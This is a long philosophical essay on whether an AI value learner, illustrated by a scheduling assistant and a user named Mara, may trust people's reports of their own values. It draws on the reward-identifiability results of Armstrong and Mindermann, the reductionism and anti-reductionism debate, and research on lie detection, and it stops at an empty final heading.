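# Testimony and Default Trust in People's Reports of Their Own Values

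## What is being asked, and why behaviour cannot answer it

In philosophy, testimony is a statement that a speaker offers, or a hearer takes, as a reason to believe it. Most of what people know about history or medicine comes from testimony, and epistemologists have long argued about when a hearer may rely on it. Philosophers of mind separately debate whether people have special authority when they speak about their own minds. Both questions arise when someone has to find out what another person values by asking.

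Suppose Mara tells her scheduling app that time with her children matters more to her than promotion, but her calendar shows that she works most weekends. The app is a value learner, a system that forms beliefs about what a person values in order to act on them, and Mara's sentence is a value report. May the app believe her by default, so long as it stays open to reasons against her reports, or must it first have evidence that they are reliable?

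The assistant can't learn what Mara prefers just by ignoring what she says and watching what she does, because it would also have to assume something about how rationally she chooses. Economists' method of revealed preference assumes that people choose rationally and infers their preferences from their choices. By that method, Mara's weekends show that she prefers promotion. There is a proof of how much such inferences depend on the assumption of rationality.

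### One pattern of behaviour, many sets of values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person with three mathematical objects. The policy, π, lists what she does in every situation. The reward, R, represents what she values by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all her skill, haste, bias and weakness of will. A planner and a reward are compatible with her behaviour when p(R) = π. A learner can observe π but needs to know R.

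Suppose the learner knows Mara's policy π completely, including what she would do in situations that never come up. Her behaviour alone still cannot rule out any reward, because for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. For π, one such planner simply returns π whatever reward it is given.

In a simplified version of Mara's case, she works on Saturdays when work is pending and stays with her children when none is. Armstrong lists several compatible pairs in a blog post on the same result, and three of them look like this when applied to her.

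| Planner | Reward | What an assistant maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest score | 1 for whatever Mara in fact does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Keep her Saturdays exactly as they are |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest score | The same numbers with a minus sign | Send her home when work is pending and to the office when none is |
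| Fixed: produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular, since every calendar scores the same |

All three accounts perfectly fit what she did every Saturday. So does the one most people would give after listening to her, that she puts her children first but underestimates how long her work will take and cannot refuse her manager.

An assistant that picks the wrong pair can do a lot of damage. The usual measure is regret, the gap between the best result available under a reward and the result a policy gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward it cannot rule out gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

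Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves the reward partly open even when the person chooses perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that an expert's behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary score attached to each situation. If we add to every action's reward the discounted score of the situation it is expected to lead to, and subtract the score of the present one, the expert behaves exactly as before. For economists' models of choice, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial estimate that always fits. It sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Experiments that change the environment and observe how people respond can sometimes narrow this kind of gap. But they may not help a learner that does not know how rational Mara is, because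 it can always attribute her next choice to another quirk in the planner.

### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

Countless theories fit any body of data, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that this remedy fails for values. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a compatible pair can be turned into one that produces the behaviour by adding a step that applies p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three pairs in the table are at or near this minimum, because a program for what Mara does needs only a few more symbols to yield "score 1 for whatever she does" or "do this regardless". Adding minus signs also takes only a few symbols, so whatever the true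 account of Mara is, another account of about the same complexity says she values the exact opposite.

That much is proven, given a reasonable choice of programming language. The rest of the argument, that a sensible account of a person is longer than the silly ones, is a conjecture with weaker support. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a sensible account must state how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the account would have to include that difference. This shows that the sensible account is long, but the shortest description of Mara's behaviour is presumably long too. If her behaviour does come from values and flawed planning, the sensible pair might be the shortest way of producing it. Nobody has ruled this out, but it would be unwise to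 rely on it, because the sensible pair would be only a couple of minus signs shorter than its own negative, and a different programming language could reverse so small a difference.

Two accounts of Mara that predict the same weekends recommend different calendars, and the assistant has to produce one calendar. One might object that the argument proves too much, because physicists can also invent silly theories that fit all the data, but those theories do not force a practical choice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post that follows up the paper, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No engineer needs to decide between Einstein and the angels, since the predictions are the same. A reader's comment under the post describes a nastier case, in which a learner might decide that a man drinks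 coffee only because of some limitation and does not really want it. The learner might equally decide that people who have never tried heroin really want it and abstain by mistake.

Common sense rules out the heroin theory. Armstrong agrees, in the discussion below his post, that a few obvious conditions eliminate the crudest pairs, but he worries about how many wrong ones remain. Anyone who adds enough conditions to exclude them all has more or less specified the answer by hand.

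Looking inside Mara's head may not settle the question either. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and judge the odds from the cards. Or she may want her opponent to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. Someone who read the algorithm she follows could tell them apart, but only if they already knew what its internal symbols stood for.

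### What has to come from outside the behaviour

Choosing between accounts of a person's values that fit the observed behaviour equally well requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which cannot itself be derived from that behaviour. They think people use such assumptions all the time. People often agree about what a third person wants and where she is being foolish, and according to the argument above, neither observation nor a preference for simplicity could have produced that agreement.

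Machine-learning researchers commonly assume noisy rationality, which means that a person takes better options more often than worse ones, according to a fixed formula. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner watching someone who is still working out how to act well. If the learner assumes only that the person's regret becomes negligible over time, it can find her favourite action in each situation but, in general, can learn nothing about how she ranks the others. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can limit its error about the whole reward. But noisy rationality treats lapses as random, and people's lapses follow patterns. If Mara underestimates her workload every Friday, the learner will treat the fifty Saturdays she loses to work as evidence that she prefers working.

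Another candidate is the normative assumption that when Mara sincerely says what matters to her, she is usually right. No record of her behaviour can establish this, because speaking is part of her behaviour. Her policy includes what she types to the assistant, so the fixed planner with the empty reward accounts for her sentence about the children as well as it accounts for the Saturdays. Proof that the words are hers would not establish it either. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* that the same digitally signed statement can be true in one world and false in another.

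Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of simply asking people about their values, since the answers can change with something as slight as the order of the questions. So the assistant has to assume something it cannot learn from watching Mara, and the open question is whether it is entitled to assume that she can be believed.

### Terms for judging a speaker's word

Under C. A. J. Coady's influential definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports, a speaker testifies only if she has the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. Mara's sentence would then be testimony only if she were already a good judge of her own values, which is what is in doubt. Jennifer Lackey's looser account requires only that the speaker reasonably intends to convey the information, or that the hearer reasonably takes her to be conveying it.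 This account suits an assistant that may come across Mara's remark in an email to her sister.

*Against Gullibility* (Fricker 1994) excludes hearers who treat utterances like barometer readings, looking for correlations between sounds and facts without regarding the speaker as telling them anything. Suppose the assistant has merely found that users who type the word "children" tend to decline evening meetings. It can predict Mara's behaviour from what she types, but it is not taking her word for anything.

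Justification is what entitles a believer to hold a belief. If the assistant formed its belief about Mara's priorities by tossing a coin, the belief might be true but would not be justified.

Tiozzo's *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* broadly defines a defeater as a consideration that reduces or removes a belief's justification. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), a bowl marked "sugar" gives you good reason to think it contains sugar, until you taste salt in your coffee. A defeater for Mara's report might indicate that the report is false, as a private note ranking promotion first would. Or it might indicate that the source is unreliable, as it would if the assistant learned that her husband was reading over her shoulder while she typed. Her weekend work counts as a defeater of the first kind only given some view of her planner. If she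 works weekends because she cannot say no to her manager, that work is not evidence against what she said.

Fricker divides a speaker's trustworthiness about a particular utterance into sincerity and competence. Mara is sincere if she believes what she says, and competent if what she sincerely says on the matter would be true. She could be insincere, typing what she thinks a good mother would type, or sincere but not competent, if she has never noticed how much promotion means to her. Fricker thinks that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner, while honest mistakes are harder to spot. An assistant that reads typed text cannot observe the speaker's manner.

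Philosophers disagree about what the assistant needs before it may take both for granted. Reductionists say it needs positive reasons to think Mara reliable, and that these reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists say it may believe her unless something counts against doing so.

### What a value report may state

How likely Mara is to be right depends on what she is reporting, and the word "values" covers several different things.

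She may report a taste, such as liking early starts. Fricker groups people's tastes with their names and places of work, as matters on which ordinary people are nearly always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly gives the kind of music one's friends like as an example of something on which their word is highly reliable.

She may report a present desire, such as wanting to be at home this Saturday. If the desire has gone by Friday, the report was still true when she made it, though the assistant would be unwise to keep acting on it.

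Mara's sentence about her children and promotion makes a more ambitious claim, because it states a priority between goods. It compares two things across many situations, including some she has never faced, so the good record of people's reports about music is weak evidence that she has the comparison right. She may not even have a ranking to report. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) works out what happens when a learner makes someone choose between options that she cannot compare. She sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, so even if she is fully rational, she looks to the learner like someone who makes random errors. If Mara cannot compare children and promotion, her report is false, and the opposite report would be false too.

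Finally, she may report a value she endorses on reflection, meaning that she has thought it over and stands by putting her children first. This can be true even on a Friday evening when she most wants to finish a presentation. It can also be false in a way that a report of a desire cannot, for instance if she has never thought it over or would change her mind once she did.

None of these is moral testimony, which is a claim that something is good or right, rather than that the speaker values it. An example is "Parents ought to put their children before their careers." Many philosophers doubt that a hearer can properly take such a claim on someone's word. In the encyclopedia's example, a friend's word is plainly enough to justify believing that the taco truck is open, but much less clearly enough to justify believing that eating its beef is wrong. Those doubts do not automatically apply to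 value reports, because an assistant that takes Mara's word forms a belief about Mara, which it can hold without an opinion on how parents should live. Value reports and moral testimony are easiest to confuse when the speaker endorses the value on reflection, since Mara may well endorse putting her children first because she thinks it right. Even then, she could be correct about what she values while being mistaken about what parents owe their children.

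## Reductionism: believing a speaker only with reasons

On the reductionist view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as the Positive Reasons thesis, the assistant is justified in believing Mara if and only if it meets two conditions. It must have positive reasons to think her testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. It must also have no unanswered reason to doubt what she says. So if the assistant has no evidence either way about Mara, it should not believe her, even if she happens to be right.

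Reductionism is named for reducing trust in testimony to more basic ways of knowing. The hearer perceives that someone has said something, remembers how such statements have turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true. Reductionists think that requiring anything less would permit gullibility. If hearers needed no positive reasons, they could justifiably believe a random blogger as long as they knew nothing against him.

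The view goes back at least to 1748, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that we learn that one thing goes with another only by repeatedly finding them together, never by reasoning alone. He saw no reason to make an exception for what people tell us. Experience has taught us that people usually have tolerable memories, some inclination to tell the truth, and a sense of shame when caught lying. How far we should trust a report depends on how often reports of that kind have proved true. Hume's example of an unreliable kind is village gossip about marriages. Neighbours say that two young people of equal rank will marry as soon as they have met twice, so sensible people wait for better evidence. He also advises suspicion when witnesses hesitate, insist too violently, or have a stake in what they say.

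By this standard, the assistant needs to know how often people's statements about their priorities have matched their actual priorities, not how honest the app's users are in general. That requires a record of the priorities as well as the statements, and it is not obvious where anyone would get one. Few philosophers today accept anything close to Hume's full view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. Most of those who require positive reasons do not require enough past observations to support the whole inference.

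### Reliable in general, or reliable here

Global reductionists hold that a hearer needs reasons to think that testimony is generally reliable. Such reasons are hard to get without relying on testimony. To check what Alice told me, I may have to ask Bill, and to check what Bill told me, I may have to ask Carly. Eventually I come back to Alice, or else I keep asking new people forever. No one has time to personally confirm a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology either.

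Even a successful check would not help much, because testimony is too varied for a single rate of reliability to be useful. Fricker calls it a "rag-bag" category, since how likely people are to be right depends on what they are talking about and how well placed they are to know it. Suppose the makers of Mara's app found that 95 per cent of what users type into it is true. Most of what they type would be addresses and dental appointments, so the assistant could infer very little from that figure about whether a sentence on children and promotion is true.

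Local reductionists ask only for reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. If a friend tells you he has a new puppy, your reason to believe him might be that you visited after similar announcements in the past and found a dog each time. Fricker, a local reductionist, grants that nobody could verify testimony as a whole, since children acquire their language and much of their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. But an adult can use that picture to judge a particular speaker.

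Her standard is looser than the encyclopedia's wording suggests, because much of the adult's picture came from testimony. But she does rule out relying on the word of the speaker being assessed. The assistant could therefore use what it has learned from others about people in Mara's position, but not Mara's own assurance that she knows herself well.

### How Fricker's hearer assesses a speaker

*Against Gullibility* opposes the idea that hearers have a "presumptive right" to assume, without investigation, that a speaker is trustworthy, unless they know of strong evidence that she is not. One argument for such a right is that hearers cannot independently confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, so without this right nobody could learn anything from testimony. Fricker answers by describing how ordinary hearers do confirm it.

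Fricker asks what a hearer would have to know to infer "her children come first" from "Mara said that her children come first". Logically, it would be enough to know that if Mara said it, it is true. But the assistant might know that only because it had already learned Mara's priorities from another source, in which case it would have learned nothing from her word. Fricker therefore requires the hearer to know something about the speaker herself, namely that she is sincere in this utterance and competent on the matter. Because this requirement concerns a single utterance, someone who is wrong about most things can still be trustworthy about what she had for breakfast.

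Sincerity and competence are both part of the speaker's psychology, so the hearer assesses them by forming a psychological theory of her, just detailed enough to explain why she said this now. When a reliable friend claims to have seen flying saucers, we wonder whether she has gone mad, was tricked, is joking, or really saw them, and whether we believe her depends on which explanation we settle on. Fricker thinks this is better than relying on a speaker's track record, and that it should override the track record when the two conflict. She alludes to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected its feeder to go on feeding it until the day the feeder killed it. Fricker remarks that the chicken would have been less surprised by the feeder's intentions if it had interpreted the feeder.

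The assistant would have to ask why Mara typed her sentence. She may want it to keep her Saturdays free, or she may have felt that a mother ought to give that answer. Any such explanation attributes wants and beliefs to her, and her wants are what the assistant is trying to find out. Fricker can set this difficulty aside because the hearers she describes already share a common-sense psychology, and she says she is working within it. A value learner has that psychology only if someone supplied it or it learned it from people. The assistant cannot assess Mara without this psychology, which already includes many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed the assistant could not get from behaviour.

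The assessment need not take much effort. Fricker requires hearers to stay alert throughout the conversation, so that they would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. Much of this happens without conscious thought, and a hearer who has done it may be able to say only that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal".

Within this assessment, trustworthiness can be the default position, meaning that a hearer concludes the speaker is trustworthy if she has looked for contrary signs and found none. A presumptive right to believe the speaker excuses her from looking. An assistant with the default and an assistant with the right would usually both believe Mara, but the difference would matter if a message about her priorities arrived from her manager's laptop. The assistant with the default would have to be one that notices where messages come from, while the assistant with the right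 could believe the message without checking.

Fricker argues that a right to believe speakers would not be a right at all if it came with a duty to monitor them. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied that anti-reductionists can also require hearers to be sensitive to warning signs, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute may now be about labels. The label matters little to someone designing the assistant if both reductionists and anti-reductionists want it to monitor for warning signs. But they still disagree about what the assistant may believe when it finds none and the subject is one people are often wrong about.

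### How far "one's tastes" reaches

A hearer may presume by default that a speaker is sincere on any topic, but may presume competence only on matters where, according to common sense, people are nearly always right. Fricker includes everyday perceptions of familiar things, rough memories of very recent events, and basic facts about oneself, such as "one's name, where one works, one's tastes, etc." A hearer may believe a complete stranger who seems sincere on these matters, unless something in the stranger's manner or circumstances suggests otherwise. On other matters, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's relevant talents and circumstances.

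This is a large concession for a reductionist, and it brings Fricker close to default trust in at least some reports about oneself. She grants it because people are in fact nearly always right about such things, not because the self is special. In a community where people were often wrong about them, the defaults would lapse. Evidence that people often misreport their tastes would therefore count directly against trusting them by default. Some philosophers would instead base trust on the idea that attributing beliefs and desires to people partly means treating them as mostly sincere and mostly right. Fricker rejects this ground. She argues that even if such a principle governs an ideal interpretation based on all the evidence about someone, it does not carry over to a hearer who has met the speaker only briefly.

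The concession clearly covers Mara's liking for early starts. Her wish to be at home this Saturday is not on the list, but Fricker says elsewhere that we can expect even a notoriously inaccurate person to be right about having a headache. A present desire seems more like a headache than like a theory about oneself, so the default plausibly covers it too.

Mara's claim that her children matter more to her than promotion is harder to fit in. The test is whether people are nearly always right about a subject, however personal it is, and common sense does not tell us that they are nearly always right about their priorities. This is a problem even if the claim might count as a taste or fall under the "etc." Most people know someone who swore that family came first and discovered otherwise when a good job came up abroad. Fricker also warns that a generally trustworthy person may be less reliable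 on a matter in which she is emotionally involved, or one that is notoriously tricky, and Mara's claim involves both. So the assistant may take her to be sincere, but before it takes her to be right it needs to know more about her, perhaps that she has faced such choices before and is usually frank with herself about unwelcome facts.

If Mara says that she endorses a value on reflection, the default covers only part of her report. She can probably remember whether she thought the matter over last week, because that is a recent event in her own life. But she is also predicting that she would stand by her conclusion after thinking longer, and people are often wrong when they make predictions about themselves.

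The consequences of error support the same conclusion. Fricker observes that when it matters greatly whether a statement is true, we are less ready to accept it without checking the speaker's credentials, though she leaves this for a fuller treatment. If the assistant is wrong about early starts, Mara has a bad Tuesday and corrects the assistant, but if it is wrong about her priorities, it may decline the meetings that would have led to her promotion, and she may never find out.

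### Children and strangers

Three-year-olds believe what their parents tell them, and at least some of those beliefs seem justified. Yet a three-year-old has not lived long enough to confirm many of her parents' statements, so reductionism seems to imply that her beliefs are unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Fricker responded in a 1995 paper by requiring positive reasons of adults but not of children who are still developing. She had conceded less in the earlier *Against Gullibility*, where she noted that children learn to lie remarkably early and so may soon grasp that speakers can say false things. She also suggested that anyone who finds her theory too demanding may be objecting to the requirement that knowledge be justified.

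The exemption for children is reasonable if they need to trust people before they can learn to assess them. By the same reasoning, the exemption might apply to a value learner that knew nothing about human beings, but it would no longer apply once the learner knew enough to judge when people are likely to be mistaken.

Adults face a similar problem with strangers. You arrive in a new country and ask someone in the street where your hotel is, and she says it's three blocks down the road. You know nothing about her and little about how honestly people there answer such questions, but you seem justified in believing her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Kenyon replies that a hearer who knows very little about the speaker can still draw on the context. You might notice, for instance, that she answered at once and had nothing to gain by misleading you.

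When Mara installs the app, it has no history with her, but the context provides a reason of this kind to believe her. She will have to live with the calendar that her answers produce, so lying would be against her interest. That is a fairly good reason to think she is sincere, but it does not show that she knows her priorities. In the street, by contrast, you can at least assume that someone who lives nearby has walked past the hotel.

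### Can hearers tell when someone is lying?

Fricker claimed in 1994 that few people are expert liars and that insincerity very often shows. Psychologists have tested this many times, typically by asking people to watch or listen to speakers, about half of whom are lying, and judge which ones are. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special aids or training. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies. Two earlier reviews had put overall accuracy at about 57 per cent.

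Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, uses such figures to argue that monitoring is hardly better than blind trust. People lean towards believing what they hear. In the averages he uses, they judge 77.9 per cent of honest statements to be honest, but they also accept 65.1 per cent of lies. He points out that the right measure is the share of accepted statements that are honest, rather than overall accuracy, because a hearer who thinks a speaker is lying forms no belief. That share depends heavily on how many speakers are honest. The table applies his formula to two rates of honesty and assumes, for simplicity, that a blindly trusting hearer accepts everything.

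| Out of 100 statements | Honest statements believed | Lies believed | Share of believed statements that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 honest, hearer monitors | 39.0 | 32.6 | 54.5% |
| 50 honest, hearer trusts blindly | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 90 honest, hearer monitors | 70.1 | 6.5 | 91.5% |
| 90 honest, hearer trusts blindly | 90 | 10 | 90% |

When 90 statements in 100 are honest, the monitoring hearer rejects about 20 truths to avoid three or four lies. Most of what she believes is true mainly because most speakers are honest. Michaelian admits that nobody has a good estimate of how often people are honest. In one study people reported telling only one or two lies a day on average, though an older study found that lying was quite frequent.

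Later experiments also suggest that people are poor at detecting lies. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, unaided judges were right 46.5 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance. A machine-learning detector reached 66.9 per cent, so an artificial hearer might monitor speakers better than a person. But it labelled 64 per cent of the statements lies, and more than a third of those accusations were wrong. Making the hearer more suspicious would not help either. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a large replication found that trusting people are more inclined to believe others but are no better or worse at detecting lies.

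A recent paper, *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, is more encouraging for an assistant that reads typed text. People judged four true and four false statements from video, audio or a transcript, and the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The assistant may therefore lose little by not seeing Mara's face. Many people take averted eyes and fidgeting as signs of lying, though neither seems to be related to it. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combined results from 153 samples, found that people also strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence. A hearer who makes this association could easily mistake someone who is honestly unsure of her values for a liar.

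### Screening by what the hearer already knows

In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker responds to this research, mainly to the philosopher Joseph Shieber's use of it against views like hers. She first argues that reliability depends on the environment. If researchers led people through a room of holograms and trick mirrors, they would find that people misperceived things, but this would not show that sight is unreliable in ordinary surroundings. Similarly, she imagines a teenager, Ella, whose friends seldom lie, and blush when they do. Ella can tell when they are lying, but she loses this ability when she moves to a school full of practised liars, although her skills have not changed.

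Her second point is that the experiments test whether people can spot lies from the speaker's demeanour, while hearers in ordinary life have much more evidence. They know roughly how truthful this type of person is about this type of subject, and they may know the speaker's past record. Above all, they can work out what the speaker wants to achieve by speaking and whether that gives her a motive to lie. They can also treat a statement with some doubt, an option that experiments usually do not offer. This argument puts much less weight on the speaker's manner than Fricker did in 1994, but it fits her earlier idea that a hearer should explain why the speaker said what she did.

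Some evidence supports her view. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, people had to judge whether another person was lying to them. Those who relied more on the statistical likelihood of a lie were better at it, while relying on their own behavior was not related to doing better.

Michaelian cites contrary evidence from a 2002 study of how people had discovered lies in ordinary life. Information from third parties played a part in 52 per cent of cases and physical evidence in 31 per cent. The speaker's behaviour was enough by itself in only about 2 per cent, which supports Fricker's claim that demeanour is not the main thing. But the hearer's prior knowledge exposed the lie in only 2.1 per cent, which is a difficulty for her view. The study may undercount such cases, since someone who never believed a salesman might not remember discovering his lie. Fricker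 leaves open whether ordinary hearers screen well enough, and thinks they could learn to do better if they do not.

In that study, people uncovered fewer than 15 per cent of the lies while the speaker was telling them. Michaelian concludes that what hearers would find out later often protects them more than what they notice during the conversation. This protection works only if they can trace a belief to its source, and people often forget where they heard something. An assistant could store Mara's sentence with the date and circumstances in which she typed it, and reconsider everything it inferred from that sentence if new evidence came in.

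Knowledge of motives would also help it judge her sincerity. Mara has little reason to deceive her own calendar, though she would have more if her employer could read it. But the research on lying offers almost no help in judging her competence. Michaelian deliberately sets competence aside, granting that hearers usually judge it well from what they already know of the speaker. Fricker explains how they do this with strangers. They trust the man in oily overalls about the car and the doctor about the illness, and in a reasonably well-ordered society these outward signs are a good guide. But no comparable sign shows that someone is a good judge of her own priorities. If Mara sincerely but wrongly believes that her children come first, even a perfect lie detector would classify her statement as honest.

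## Anti-reductionism: believing a speaker unless there is reason not to

Anti-reductionists think the assistant may believe Mara without first collecting evidence that she is reliable. Their thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Presumptive Right, is that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if the hearer has no undefeated defeater, which is a reason for doubt that other evidence has not cancelled. The private note ranking promotion first would be a defeater for Mara's report, but it would itself be defeated if the assistant learned that she wrote it as a joke.

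Fricker attacks a version of anti-reductionism that covers every subject and excuses the hearer from investigating the speaker. To defend her belief, the hearer need only say, "Someone told me so." She doesn't have to add that people mostly tell the truth. If she had to, her belief would be an ordinary inference from experience, which is what reductionists ask for.

Some anti-reductionists claim less than this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Graham holds that a speaker's word always gives the hearer some justification, though not always enough to make the belief justified. On this view, an assistant that deals in probabilities would give Mara's word some weight from the start, but how much remains open.

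### Reid's appeal to human nature

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that nature gives speakers a disposition to tell the truth and hearers a matching disposition to believe them, along with some sense of when not to. We rely on our eyes without first proving that they are reliable, and Reid thought we have similar grounds for relying on what people tell us.

Reid argues that trust is natural because it is strongest in childhood and experience limits it. If people learned to trust from experience, their trust would grow as their experience did. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* restates the idea as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", which people gradually learn to override. They don't all learn the same exceptions, so two adults may respond differently to the same statement.

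Few people dispute that children are credulous, but it does not follow that they are justified in believing what they are told. The reductionist James Van Cleve accepts that children believe nearly everything they hear, but says that this is useful to them and does not give their beliefs epistemic justification.

Reid's premise that speakers are disposed to tell the truth faces what Simion and Kelp call the source problem (*How to Be an Anti-Reductionist*, 2020). People are free to lie and tend to look after their own interests, which often differ from the hearer's, so we should expect a lot of lying. Reid's argument requires the disposition to tell the truth to prevail most of the time. It would help if hearers were good at sensing when to be suspicious, but the experiments on lie detection suggest that they aren't.

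Philosophers also dispute the comparison with eyesight. Paul Faulkner objects that a speaker, unlike a tree, can choose to mislead us. Christopher Green replies that people deceive our eyes too, for instance with fake objects. Reid himself admitted that we rely on a speaker's authority when we believe her, but have no such authority for believing our senses. The assistant faces a different problem, because a natural disposition to tell the truth would lead Mara to say what she believes about her priorities but would not make that belief correct.

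### Burge's appeal to reason

Tyler Burge's defence of trust, first published in 1993, makes no use of human nature. His Acceptance Principle is that a person is entitled to accept whatever she understands and someone presents to her as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He calls this an entitlement because the hearer can have it without being able to say what supports it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out the core of the argument in three lines:

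1. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source.
2. Rationality is a sign of truth.
3. So intelligible speech is a sign of truth.

Burge means "sign" defeasibly throughout, so particular lies and mistakes don't refute him.

Burge supports the first premise by arguing that a speaker who puts a thought into words must have beliefs and intentions, and must use reasons in forming them. An example of Green's raises a doubt about this. A bank's computer telephones a customer about suspicious activity on her account, and she may not be able to tell its voice from a person's. Burge could reply that a rational person programmed it. That is a fair answer for a recorded warning, but if Mara lets a chatbot draft her messages, the fact that they are intelligible is poor evidence of what she thinks.

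The second premise starts from the fact that rational beings have many true beliefs, because they perceive, remember, reason and correct their mistakes. Graham admits that for a long time he could not see why they should also say what is true, since a rational person may lie when it suits her. Burge had seen this difficulty and answered that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. A liar may be acting sensibly on balance, but she creates a "disunity among functions of reason". A hearer with no special grounds for suspicion may presume that the speaker is free of this disunity.

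Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle and thinks that speakers are in fact reliably sincere, but he doubts that Burge has derived either from the nature of reason. Reason plausibly has the function of giving each person true beliefs, whether or not she would like them. A wife who talks herself out of believing in her husband's affair is in one way irrational, even if her life goes better as a result. But it doesn't follow that her reason also has the function of giving other people true beliefs. Telling someone something is an action, and we judge actions by practical reasons. If Susan naps instead of walking because she would rather rest, her reason has not failed in any way, and the same may be true of someone who weighs her reasons and decides to lie. To derive sincerity from the nature of reason, Burge needs a further argument that lying to someone else is a failure of reason, as self-deception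 is.

Even if reason has the function of informing others, it may not inform them reliably. Most of the alarms from a rabbit's danger detector may be false, because the detector only has to work often enough to keep rabbits alive.

Graham has a separate doubt about competence. Much of what people tell us comes from perception, and Burge came to think that perception is not necessarily reliable, even in normal conditions. Burge's argument may then show only that testimony resembles memory, which preserves false beliefs as faithfully as true ones. If Mara is wrong about her priorities, she passes the mistake on to the assistant even when she reports them sincerely. Burge's argument is stronger for conclusions that people reach by reasoning alone, so it matters whether Mara knows her values by reasoning or by something more like observing herself.

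On a related point, Burge once held that a belief based on testimony can sometimes have a warrant that does not depend on sense experience. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that Burge had dropped this claim by 2011 but still held that the reliability of testimony has a basis in reason.

### Arguing from what we already know

Fricker calls another argument for the presumptive right "transcendental", because it starts from something we plainly have and works out what must be true for us to have it. It runs:

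1. People can and often do gain knowledge from testimony.
2. In general, a hearer cannot independently confirm that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people gain knowledge from testimony only if hearers have a presumptive right to trust speakers.
4. So hearers have this right.

One could reject the first premise and accept that we know much less than we think. Van Cleve accepts something like this about children. Fricker does not accept it about adults, and argues against the second premise instead.

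Coady made the best-known case for that premise. He also raised the objections that checking testimony is circular and that it takes too long, both of which trouble global reductionists. He pointed out that when Hume describes the experience that is supposed to support our trust in testimony, he includes other people's observations, which he could know about only from their testimony. Without those reports, each hearer has only her own observations as evidence.

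Van Cleve thinks the checks we have made ourselves may be enough to justify trusting testimony. He says he has confirmed thousands of statements, some about the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal and many more about whether there was beer in the fridge. He thinks it doesn't matter that these are a small fraction of what he has heard, as long as most of his checks confirmed what he was told. This reasoning is sound only if the unchecked statements resemble the checked ones, and a statement about beer is not much like a statement about one's own priorities. Tomoji Shogenji adds that we also test testimony without meaning to. Whenever we act on what people have told us and things turn out as we expected, we gain a little more evidence that testimony is reliable.

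Coady also argued, more ambitiously, that we could not understand testimony at all unless it were generally reliable. Someone learning a Martian language could only begin by matching the Martians' words to what is going on around them, which assumes that what they say is mostly true. Graham answers with an imaginary community whose members are honest and understand one another well, but have such poor memories and perception that most of their beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings are false. Similarly, people might understand each other's talk of priorities and still often be wrong about their own. Shogenji draws a reductionist conclusion from Coady's argument. If hearers can understand only speakers who are generally reliable, then any evidence that they understand is also evidence of reliability, which gives them the positive reasons that reductionists wanted.

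Fricker answers that the difficulties Coady raises about checking arise only for testimony as a whole, whereas the second premise is about a given speaker. I can find out whether my neighbour exaggerates even though I cannot rebuild my whole picture of the world without help.

The argument has a further weakness when applied to value reports, because its first premise would have to be that we often learn what people value from what they tell us. If this seems true to us but we have no way to confirm such reports, we could conclude that we have a right to trust them, or equally that we know less about one another's values than we thought.

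### The blogger and the aliens' notebook

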